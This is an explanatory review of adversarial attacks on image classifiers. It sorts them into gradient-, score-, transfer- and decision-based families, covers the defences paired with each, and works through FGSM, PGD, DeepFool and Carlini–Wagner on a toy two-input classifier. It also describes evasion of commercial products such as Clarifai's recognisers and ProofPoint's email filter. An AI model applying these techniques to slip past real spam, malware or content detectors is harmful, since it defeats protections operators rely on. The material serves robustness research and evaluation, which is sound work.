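# Gradient-based, score-based and transfer-based adversarial attacks, and the defences against each

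## Classifiers, adversarial examples and how attacks are measured

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and an altered copy that it labels as something else, although the two look the same to a person. Attacks differ mainly in the information they use, which may be the classifier's gradients, the scores it returns, or a substitute model that the attacker controls. Researchers describe these attacks in the same terms and measure their success in the same way.

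### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A greyscale image holds one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these values through successive layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. For each class, the last layer computes a raw number called a logit.

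The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. "Scores" means the logits or probabilities that an attacker can see.

Most of the experiments use one of three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, at 32×32 pixels. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes and is by far the hardest. Ordinary networks do well on unaltered images from all three. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used standard networks with an accuracy of 99.3% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet.

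Real networks have far too many weights to follow by hand, but a classifier with two inputs is enough to show how most attacks work. Call the inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and let

z = 3a − 2b.

With only two classes, the classifier needs just one logit, z. It outputs class A if z is positive and class B otherwise. The probability of class A is sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same value softmax gives class A when the two logits are z and 0. For the input (0.5, 0.4), z is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the probability of class A is 0.668 and the classifier outputs A. We assume this label is correct.

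### The loss and its two gradients

A loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label. Classification usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In the example it is −ln(0.668), or about 0.40. If B were the correct label, the loss would be −ln(0.332), or about 1.10. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

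A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of its variables changes. The loss depends on both the network's weights and the input values, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. In the example, the weights are 3 and −2 and this gradient is about (−0.17, −0.13), so raising either weight a little would lower the loss on this input. A training algorithm makes many small changes of this kind to the weights, over many labelled images.

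The gradient with respect to the input measures how the loss changes when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Here it is about (−1.00, 0.66), so raising a lowers the loss and raising b increases it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the weight gradient, also computes the input gradient. The input gradient has uses outside attacks too, and Grosse and Ba, in *Optimizing the Input*, use it to visualise what a network has learned.

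In their lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set training and attack side by side as two optimisation problems. Write θ for the weights, x for the input, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the input:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y), averaged over the training data;
- attack: keep θ fixed and choose a permitted δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

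Mądry and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of ordinarily trained networks should not surprise us, because ordinary training minimises the average loss on natural data and its objective does not account for inputs chosen to cause an error.

### What counts as a small change

Athalye and colleagues define an altered image x′ as adversarial if its distance from the original image x is small and the label the classifier gives it, c(x′), differs from the true label of x. To make "small" exact, researchers measure the perturbation δ = x′ − x with a norm and set a limit on it, called the perturbation budget ε (epsilon). They also require every value of x′ to stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise x′ would not be an image.

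Most papers use one of two norms to measure the change to an input. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker moves the two inputs of the small classifier by 0.03 and 0.04, the L-infinity norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is 0.05. With a limit on the L-infinity norm, the attacker can alter every pixel at once, but each only by up to that limit. A limit on the L2 norm restricts the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few.

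The usual example of a budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm for CIFAR-10, which lets each colour value change by up to eight of its 255 steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to notice on any one pixel, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. A budget therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. Even two L2 figures may not be comparable, because some papers average the squared changes instead of summing them before taking the square root, which gives a much smaller number for the same change.

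The number of inputs also helps explain why such small changes can matter. Mądry and colleagues use the example of a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If each input can change by up to ε, the output can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of inputs, that sum can be large even when every weight is small.

Norms only approximate whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues point out that rotating an image by a few degrees preserves its content but changes many pixels by a lot, so norm budgets exclude it. Real attackers need not keep to a norm budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain,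 researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Researchers still use norm budgets because they are exact and let different groups compare results. The budgets seem best treated as a minimum requirement, since a classifier that fails on changes of 8/255 is unlikely to withstand an attacker who has more freedom.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

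An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is largest when there are many classes. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change a label from German shepherd to Doberman, so Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks there, with target classes picked at random. They add that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against.

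Researchers also disagree about how far an attacker should go. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, and uses its size as the classifier's robustness at that input. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget has no reason to stop just past the boundary between two classes, and would rather use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. The smallest change is useful for measuring how sensitive a classifier is at one point, while the strongest change within a fixed budget is closer to what a security test needs.

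### From spam filters to neural networks

The problem is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a spam filter that gave each word a weight, added up the weights and compared the sum with a threshold. This is the same form as the two-input classifier above, with words in place of a and b. A simulated spammer who knew the filter could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, designed around the spammer's exact strategy, missed only 93, but that result depends on the spammer doing what the designers assumed.

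In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested filters trained on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding about 30 well-chosen words to each message. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average.

Attacks on neural networks followed in 2013, when two groups with different aims developed similar methods. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were trying to understand what image networks learn. They searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network give an image a chosen label. They expected the changes to visibly alter the objects or the background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. In one set of examples, a network labelled several quite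 different pictures "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples".

Szegedy and colleagues also found that random noise did less damage than adversarial changes. For one small MNIST network, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, so good performance on noisy images is poor evidence that a network can resist an attack.

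The other group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector. The detector computes a continuous score and calls a file malicious when the score is zero or more. The attacker looks for the file with the lowest score within a fixed distance of the original. A score just below zero would evade the detector, but the defender could catch the file again by shifting the threshold slightly. The attacker could only add content to a PDF, because removing it was not feasible.

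### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack, for a stated norm and budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly and an untargeted attack causes errors on 57 of those 95, robust accuracy is 38%. The attack success rate is 60% if only the 95 initially correct images are counted, as in many papers. In a targeted attack, an image may receive a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted, which lowers robust accuracy but does not count as a success.

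Accuracy measured at a single budget can mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, from zero upwards. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Two classifiers' curves may cross, in which case the classifier that is more accurate on clean images is less accurate under attack at larger budgets.

True robust accuracy counts a test image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of those changes. If it finds an adversarial example, the image fails this test, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

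Biggio and Roli recount a case in which a low success rate reflected a weak attack rather than a robust classifier. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. However, their attack was suited to linear classifiers. After Biggio and colleagues devised a gradient attack for nonlinear classifiers, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

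### The masked twin

The two-input classifier has a masked twin that computes the same z = 3a − 2b, then multiplies it by 100 before applying the sigmoid. Multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign, so the twin gives every input the same label as the original, but its probabilities are very different. At (0.5, 0.4), its logit is 70 instead of 0.7, and its probability for class A is so close to 1 (about 4 parts in 10^31 below it) that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The twin's probability differs appreciably from 0 or 1 only in a thin strip along the boundary, where z lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

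Robust accuracy depends only on labels, so the original and its twin have the same true robust accuracy at every budget. If an attack works well against one and badly against the other, the difference must come from how the attack uses the scores or gradients.

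## What information each family of attack uses

Attackers who want the two-input classifier to mislabel (0.5, 0.4) may have different information about it. A gradient-based attacker has the formula z = 3a − 2b and can compute the gradient directly. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the probability of class A. Raising a to 0.51 lifts that probability from 0.668 to 0.675, so this attacker learns that lowering a will help. An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from the same test, because the label is A both times. With b unchanged, the label switches to B only when a falls below about 0.267. An attacker who cannot query the classifier at all might still try a transfer-based attack, which involves training a similar classifier and hoping that both make the same mistakes.

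### Three families and a defence for each

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted existing attacks by the information they use into gradient-based, score-based and transfer-based families. They paired each family with a defence and described attacks in all three as "surprisingly straight-forward to defend against".

Gradient-based attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so in practice they need the model's architecture and weights. Most attacks that existed in 2017 were of this kind, from the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes one step using only the signs of the gradient, to slower searches such as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The proposed defence is to mask the gradient, either by building in components that have no derivative or by training the network so that its outputs saturate. Defensive distillation,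 a training method from 2016, produces a network that saturates because it multiplies the inputs to its softmax by a constant.

Score-based attacks need the class probabilities or logits. Conceptually, they use these to estimate the gradient numerically, as in the test with a = 0.51. As a defence, Brendel and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the model, for example with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Two queries with the same image then give different scores, and this noise can hide the small difference the attacker wants to measure. They add that many robust training methods produce a sharp-edged plateau around each image, where the scores barely respond to small changes.

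Transfer-based attacks need information about the target model's training data, but not about the model itself. The attacker trains a substitute model on such data, builds adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them to the target. By 2017, attacks that used several substitutes at once had succeeded up to 100% of the time in some settings. The corresponding defence is ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the target on adversarial examples made with several other models. It did well against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 Kaggle competition.

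| Family | Access the attacker needs | Examples from 2017 or earlier | Defence paired with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input | Fast Gradient Sign Method, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner | Masked gradients |
| Score-based | The target's probabilities or logits | A version of Carlini–Wagner that estimates gradients from scores | Randomness inside the model; training that flattens the scores around each image |
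| Transfer-based | Data like the target's training data, to build a substitute | Adversarial examples built on an ensemble of substitutes | Ensemble adversarial training |
| Decision-based (added by Brendel and colleagues) | The target's final label | Boundary Attack | None proposed |

Masking and noise withhold information from the attacker but can leave the model's labels almost unchanged, so the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can find them by other means. Ensemble adversarial training aims to change the labels themselves. The evidence for the pairings is uneven, since a competition result supported ensemble adversarial training, while Brendel and colleagues cite no experiment for the effect of dropout. Their complaint was that defenders could stop many attacks so easily that researchers struggled to tell a robust model from a weak attack, which had already led to premature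 claims of robustness. They were not recommending ways to make a model secure.

Other researchers often called gradient-based attacks "white-box" attacks and score-based attacks "oracle" attacks. Brendel and colleagues wanted names based on the information an attack uses, and "oracle" does not indicate this. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had already used the word differently in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, for a target that returns only labels.

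### Why gradients outrank scores and scores outrank labels

An attacker normally gets gradients by running the model, which also produces the scores, and the highest score identifies the label. An attacker with the weights can therefore also run every score-based and label-only attack, while an attacker who sees only labels cannot run attacks that need scores or gradients. Extra access never makes the best possible attack weaker. If a gradient-based attack finds fewer adversarial examples than a label-only attack on the same model with the same budget, the gradient-based attack is using the available information poorly.

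This order describes what an attacker may see, but that information is not always useful. Suppose a service runs the masked twin and reports only the probability of the winning class. The attacker reads 1 at both a = 0.5 and a = 0.51, and learns no more than the label would reveal. A full list of unrounded scores would be much more useful, because the twin gives class B a probability of about 4 in 10^31 at the starting point, and raising a to 0.51 cuts that to about a twentieth of its value. So "has access to scores" can mean different things, depending on which scores the service returns and how it rounds them.

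Transfer-based attacks do not fit into this order. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks, describes transfer-based attacks as working offline, without interacting with the target. The attacker needs suitable data or a similar model instead. An attacker with a large labelled dataset but no query access is, in general, neither better nor worse placed than one with query access but no data. Hiding the target's scores hinders only the attacker who queries it.

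### Why labels alone became a fourth family

Brendel and colleagues added decision-based attacks, which use only the model's final decision, such as an image classifier's top label or a speech recogniser's transcribed sentence. Their Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. According to Zheng and colleagues, a score-based attack can start at the original image and track the scores as it approaches the boundary, while a label-only attack starts on the other side of the boundary because the model returns the same label everywhere near the original.

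One argument for treating label-only attacks as a separate family was that real products rarely reveal scores, and an attacker who needs only labels can also do without training data or a substitute. The other was that label-only attacks hold up better against the defences that stop the other families. This argument is strongest for masking, which can leave every label unchanged, as it does in the twin. It is weaker for randomness, which can also flip labels close to the boundary, where the Boundary Attack searches. Brendel and colleagues state that label-only attacks are more robust to simple defences than gradient-based or score-based ones, and immune to gradient masking. For randomness and robust training, they claim only that label-only attacks have the potential to be more robust. The only defence they tested was defensive distillation, which masks gradients.

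Brendel and colleagues found few precedents for attacks that use only the label. An attacker can move an input in a random direction until its label changes, but the resulting changes are plainly visible and orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. Earlier label-only methods worked only on classifiers with a simple geometry, such as linear ones. Brendel and colleagues include the 2004 spam attack by Dalvi and colleagues among these, which seems wrong, since that simulated spammer knew the filter. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who could send test messages and see which ones got through, is a better fit.

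### Sorting by what the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on classifiers by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that control training). Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption but justify it as a way to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

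These definitions are awkward when a developer publishes a classifier's weights but not its training data, which is very common. Anyone who downloads the weights can run every gradient-based attack, because the computation doesn't use the training data. Yet Vassilev and colleagues give an attacker who knows the model and its parameters, but not the training data, as an example of gray-box. In their detailed discussion of white-box attacks on classifiers, they require the attacker to know only the architecture and parameters. The term "gradient-based" avoids this difficulty because it refers to the one thing the attack needs, the gradient.

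Like Brendel and colleagues, Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based attacks. They discuss transferability under its own heading but also list it among the methods for black-box settings. Surveys differ on whether transfer-based attacks belong in the black-box category. Zheng and colleagues include them, to emphasise how much transfer adds to black-box attacks, and note that another survey does not. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) has gradient-based, score-based and decision-based attacks but no transfer family. It calls the settings for score-based and decision-based attacks "soft-label" and "hard-label" black box. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) has score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks, plus a "non-traditional" group for attacks that recolour an image,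 paste a patch on it or alter only a few pixels. That last group is based on the kind of change, so an attack in it could use the same information as any of the other groups.

The disagreement matters most when a paper reports a "black-box success rate", because the figure could come from an attacker who made thousands of queries and saw every score, or from one who made none. NIST's terms suit an organisation deciding which attackers to worry about. The 2017 names are more useful for comparing experiments, provided the paper also gives the number of queries.

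Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. It still classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026), in its bulletin announcing the draft, emphasises attacks against agentic systems, which can take actions as well as make predictions, and describes a new index for them. NIST mentions no change there to the categories for attacks on classifiers.

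### Attacks that fit more than one family

An attack may use less information than a service returns. Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two image recognition models sold by the company Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. Clarifai returned a confidence score for each class it identified, though not for all possible classes. The researchers gave their attack only the name of the top brand or celebrity, so it counts as decision-based, even though the scores would have allowed something closer to a score-based attack.

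#### Substitutes trained on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues (2016) wanted to attack models without a large labelled dataset, so they made most of the substitute's training inputs themselves and queried the target for the labels. The target computes a probability for every class, but the attacker receives only the index of the largest. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as training a substitute with "score-based queries", a description the 2016 paper does not support. Papernot and colleagues note that attackers have access to labels more often than to probabilities, but that labels carry less information about the model.

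Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack needs very little data to start. For handwritten digits, ten images of each digit are enough, and they need not come from the same source as the target's training data. This makes the attack an unusual member of the transfer family as Brendel and colleagues defined it. They cite the paper once as an attack that trains its substitute on the target's kind of data, and once as a variant that replaces those data with synthetic ones. They also say that the variant had not yet been shown to scale beyond simple datasets such as MNIST. Mahmood and Rathbun also classify the substitute attack as a transfer attack, but they describe its attacker as holding part of the original training data, which Papernot and colleagues explicitly did not use.

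"Transfer-based" is still the best name, because the attacker builds the adversarial examples on the substitute. The attacker uses the queries to train the substitute and can then attack any number of new images without querying the target again. But the attack does not fit Zheng and colleagues' description of transfer as offline work, and it shows that an attacker with label access can also obtain a substitute. Brendel and colleagues place the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues between transfer-based and decision-based. In that attack the target also labelled the substitute's training data, but the attacker had to know what kind of data the target had been trained on.

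Vassilev and colleagues mention a team of security researchers that used the same idea against a commercial product, ProofPoint's email protection system. The team trained a "shadow" model and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

#### Substitute gradients corrected with queries

Other attacks estimate the gradient with a substitute, then correct the estimate using the target's scores. Suppose the attacker's substitute for the two-input classifier has the logit 3a + b. According to its gradient, lowering either input makes class A less likely, which is right for a but wrong for b. The attacker lowers a to 0.4 and tries two values of b on the target. The probability of class A is 0.646 with b = 0.3 and 0.550 with b = 0.5, so the attacker learns from two queries to raise b. In an image with thousands of inputs, a partly correct first estimate can save many queries.

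Zheng and colleagues call such methods "surrogate-assisted score-based" attacks and found that they need fewer queries and smaller changes. Mahmood and Rathbun classify two of them, P-RGF and TREMBA, as score-based. This is reasonable because neither works without scores, but it obscures the fact that both also need a substitute. An attacker without a suitable substitute cannot expect the low query counts reported for these methods, so ranking them against purely score-based attacks by queries alone is misleading. Mahmood and Rathbun also define a decision-based attack as one that uses neither scores nor a substitute, which leaves no obvious place for an attack that corrects a substitute's gradient using only labels.

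#### A private product around a public encoder

A company may keep its classifier private but build it around an image encoder that anyone can download. The encoder g turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, and the company's own final layer h turns the features into scores. The product as a whole computes h(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of its loss with respect to the image is

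Jᵀv,

where the matrix J describes how each feature responds to each pixel value, and v describes how the loss responds to each feature. The attacker can compute J from the public encoder but does not know v.

Without any queries, an attacker with a copy of the target's encoder can change an image until its features resemble those of an image from another class, then submit it. This is a transfer-based attack with an unusually good substitute, because the target runs the same encoder. If the product returns scores, the attacker can also estimate v, the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's features. A small step of size t in a direction d changes the loss by about t × v·(Jd), where J is the encoder's Jacobian, so each such query gives one linear equation for v. An encoder with 512 features requires 512 suitable steps, whereas testing every value in a 224×224 colour image separately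 requires 150,528. If the scores are precise and the company has not retrained the encoder, the attacker can recover the full gradient of a nominally closed model.

The closest match in the NIST taxonomy is a gray-box attacker who knows the feature representation. Vassilev and colleagues consider this assumption important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. But the term "gray-box" is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is, because it also covers someone who knows only the architecture and can't compute any of J.

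### Knowing the model and knowing the defence

An attacker can know a model well without knowing how the defender protects it. Li and colleagues cite an example in which the attacker has access to the classifier but not to the design of a separate detector for adversarial examples. They call this gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues use that term for partial knowledge of the model, and their definition of white-box includes knowledge of the defences.

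It is clearer to treat an attacker's knowledge of the classifier separately from their knowledge of its defence. If the defender has trained the protection into the weights, anyone who has the weights has the protection too. But a detector, or a program that watches for suspicious queries, sits outside the classifier, so its design can stay secret even after the classifier leaks. Attackers can also know the defence without knowing the weights. For example, customers of a closed service may read in its documentation that it adds random noise to its scores, and can respond by averaging repeated answers.

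Attackers also don't always use all the information available to them. Someone who has the masked twin's code and runs an ordinary gradient-based attack on its loss gets a gradient of zero, because the computer has rounded the probability of class A to 1. Someone who notices the multiplication by 100 can remove it and recover the original classifier's gradient exactly. Both have complete access, but only the second has carried out an adaptive attack, which is one designed for the defence it faces. When a paper reports that a defence withstood "white-box attacks", it is therefore worth checking whether anyone adapted the attacks to that defence.

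An attacker can sometimes evade a defence without knowing that it exists. Papernot and colleagues found that their attack evaded previously published defences. They attribute this to the attacker crafting adversarial examples on a substitute model, which a defence on the target does not affect.

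## Gradient-based attacks

A gradient-based attacker looks for a permitted change to the image that raises the loss enough to change the predicted label. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current image, so attacks differ in how far they move before recomputing it. They also differ in which loss they use.

### One signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one backpropagation pass, whereas the 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues ran a slow optimisation for every image. With ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the input, the formula is

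x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

On the two-input classifier z = 3a − 2b, the loss gradient at (0.5, 0.4) has signs −1 and +1. With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves the input to (0.3, 0.6). The logit z falls from 0.7 to −0.3 and the probability of class A falls from 0.668 to 0.426, so the predicted label changes from A to B.

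An L-infinity budget limits the change to each input separately, so moving b by the full 0.2 doesn't leave any less for a. The attack can therefore ignore the sizes of the gradient's entries and use only their signs. For a linear score the result is exact, and no other change within the budget would lower z further.

### Why tiny changes are enough

A change of up to ε in each input shifts a linear score w·x by at most

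ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, or against it to lower the score. In the example, the shift of 1.0 equals 0.2 × (3 + 2).

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if n inputs have weights with an average magnitude of m, the maximum shift is εmn. The shift grows with n even though the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. With a budget of 8/255, it is about 96m for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and would be about 0.06m for two inputs. This growth stops only if the weights shrink in proportion as n increases.

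Random noise does far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by ε at random and the weights have equal size, the typical shift is εm√n. The signed change is √n times more effective, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10, which helps explain why noise affected the 2013 networks so much less than adversarial changes did. For the same reason, training on noise gives little protection against the attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel, it mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

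The argument is about linear models, and it predicts their behaviour well. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but MNIST pixels are almost all either black or white, so people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear components that are easy to train. As evidence, they cited how well FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation and takes little compute, worked on networks. One CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

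*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they compute a single linear function within each of a huge number of small regions. Taken literally, the linear explanation implies that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different ones, and that networks are much less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

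These findings are compatible, since a curve can have many small kinks and still follow a roughly straight path. Networks do not seem to be exactly linear, but rough linearity is enough for a single-step attack to work. Because the linearity is only rough, attacks that recompute the gradient along the way may improve on this.

### Small steps, projection and random starts

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated FGSM with a small step size α, which gives the basic iterative method (BIM):

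x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₖ, y))).

Clip moves any value that differs from the original image by more than ε back to the edge of the budget, and keeps all values within the valid pixel range. The experiments used steps of one brightness level out of 255, and ten steps for a budget of 8/255.

In their tests on 50,000 ImageNet images, FGSM's single step halved the classifier's accuracy with a budget of only 2/255, but larger budgets hardly lowered it further until about 32/255. Beyond that, accuracy fell largely because the noise was destroying the picture. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48/255. A targeted version of BIM, which aimed for the class with the lowest predicted probability, caused errors on most images even with small budgets.

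Projected gradient descent (PGD), as popularised by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget. Projection moves a point that has left the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this is the clipping BIM already does. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself rather than its signs, then shrinks the whole change δ to length ε if it is longer.

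Suppose PGD attacks the two-input classifier with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, and the random start is (0.6, 0.3). The first three steps move the input to (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.6). A fourth would reach (0.2, 0.7), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.3, 0.6). PGD does no better than FGSM here because the gradient's signs never change. In a network, the signs can change at every step, and different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples. Attackers therefore often run PGD several times and keep the best result.

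Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find a much higher loss than PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Stopping an attack too early can make a classifier look much stronger than it is. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under FGSM, but only 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Restarting the attack also lowered accuracy on MNIST, from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with twenty, at 40 steps per start.

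### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

FGSM, BIM and PGD work within a fixed budget, whereas DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. For a two-class linear classifier with logit f(x) and weights w, the smallest L2 change is the perpendicular step to the boundary:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

In the example, f(x) is 0.7 and ‖w‖₂² is 9 + 4 = 13, so r is about (−0.16, 0.11). Its length is 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the FGSM change. The step ends on the boundary, where z = 0, so DeepFool multiplies r by 1.02 to cross it.

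A network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class by dividing the gap between the two logits by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. The nearest boundary may not be with the class that has the second-highest logit. For example, the boundary with a class that trails by 1 is 0.1 away if the norm is 10, while the boundary with a class that trails by 0.5 is 0.25 away if the norm is 2.

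*DeepFool* reports changes about a fifth the size of FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and smaller still on ImageNet. These sizes are measured in the L2 norm, which favours DeepFool because FGSM is designed for L-infinity. The comparison with the 2013 attack is fairer, since both minimise the L2 norm. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool found slightly smaller changes in 1.1 seconds per image, against more than 50 seconds for the older method. DeepFool takes the step that looks shortest at each iteration, so it can miss the true minimum, and the standard version can't target a chosen label.

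### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also looked for the smallest change, but one that produces a chosen label t. They kept the 2013 idea of minimising the size of the change and a misclassification term together, and redesigned both the term and the way to keep pixels valid. Their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The first part of f measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit. Once the target's logit is the largest by κ, f stops falling, and only the size of the change to the input affects the objective. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary. A larger κ makes the model more confident in the wrong class.

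The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On the two-input classifier with target B and κ = 0, setting c to 0.05 lowers z only to 0.375, because a larger change would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the weighted loss term. The attack reaches the boundary once c is about 0.108, at the same point that DeepFool found. Nobody can calculate this value in advance for a network, so Carlini and Wagner used a binary search that tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each. This makes the attack far slower than PGD.

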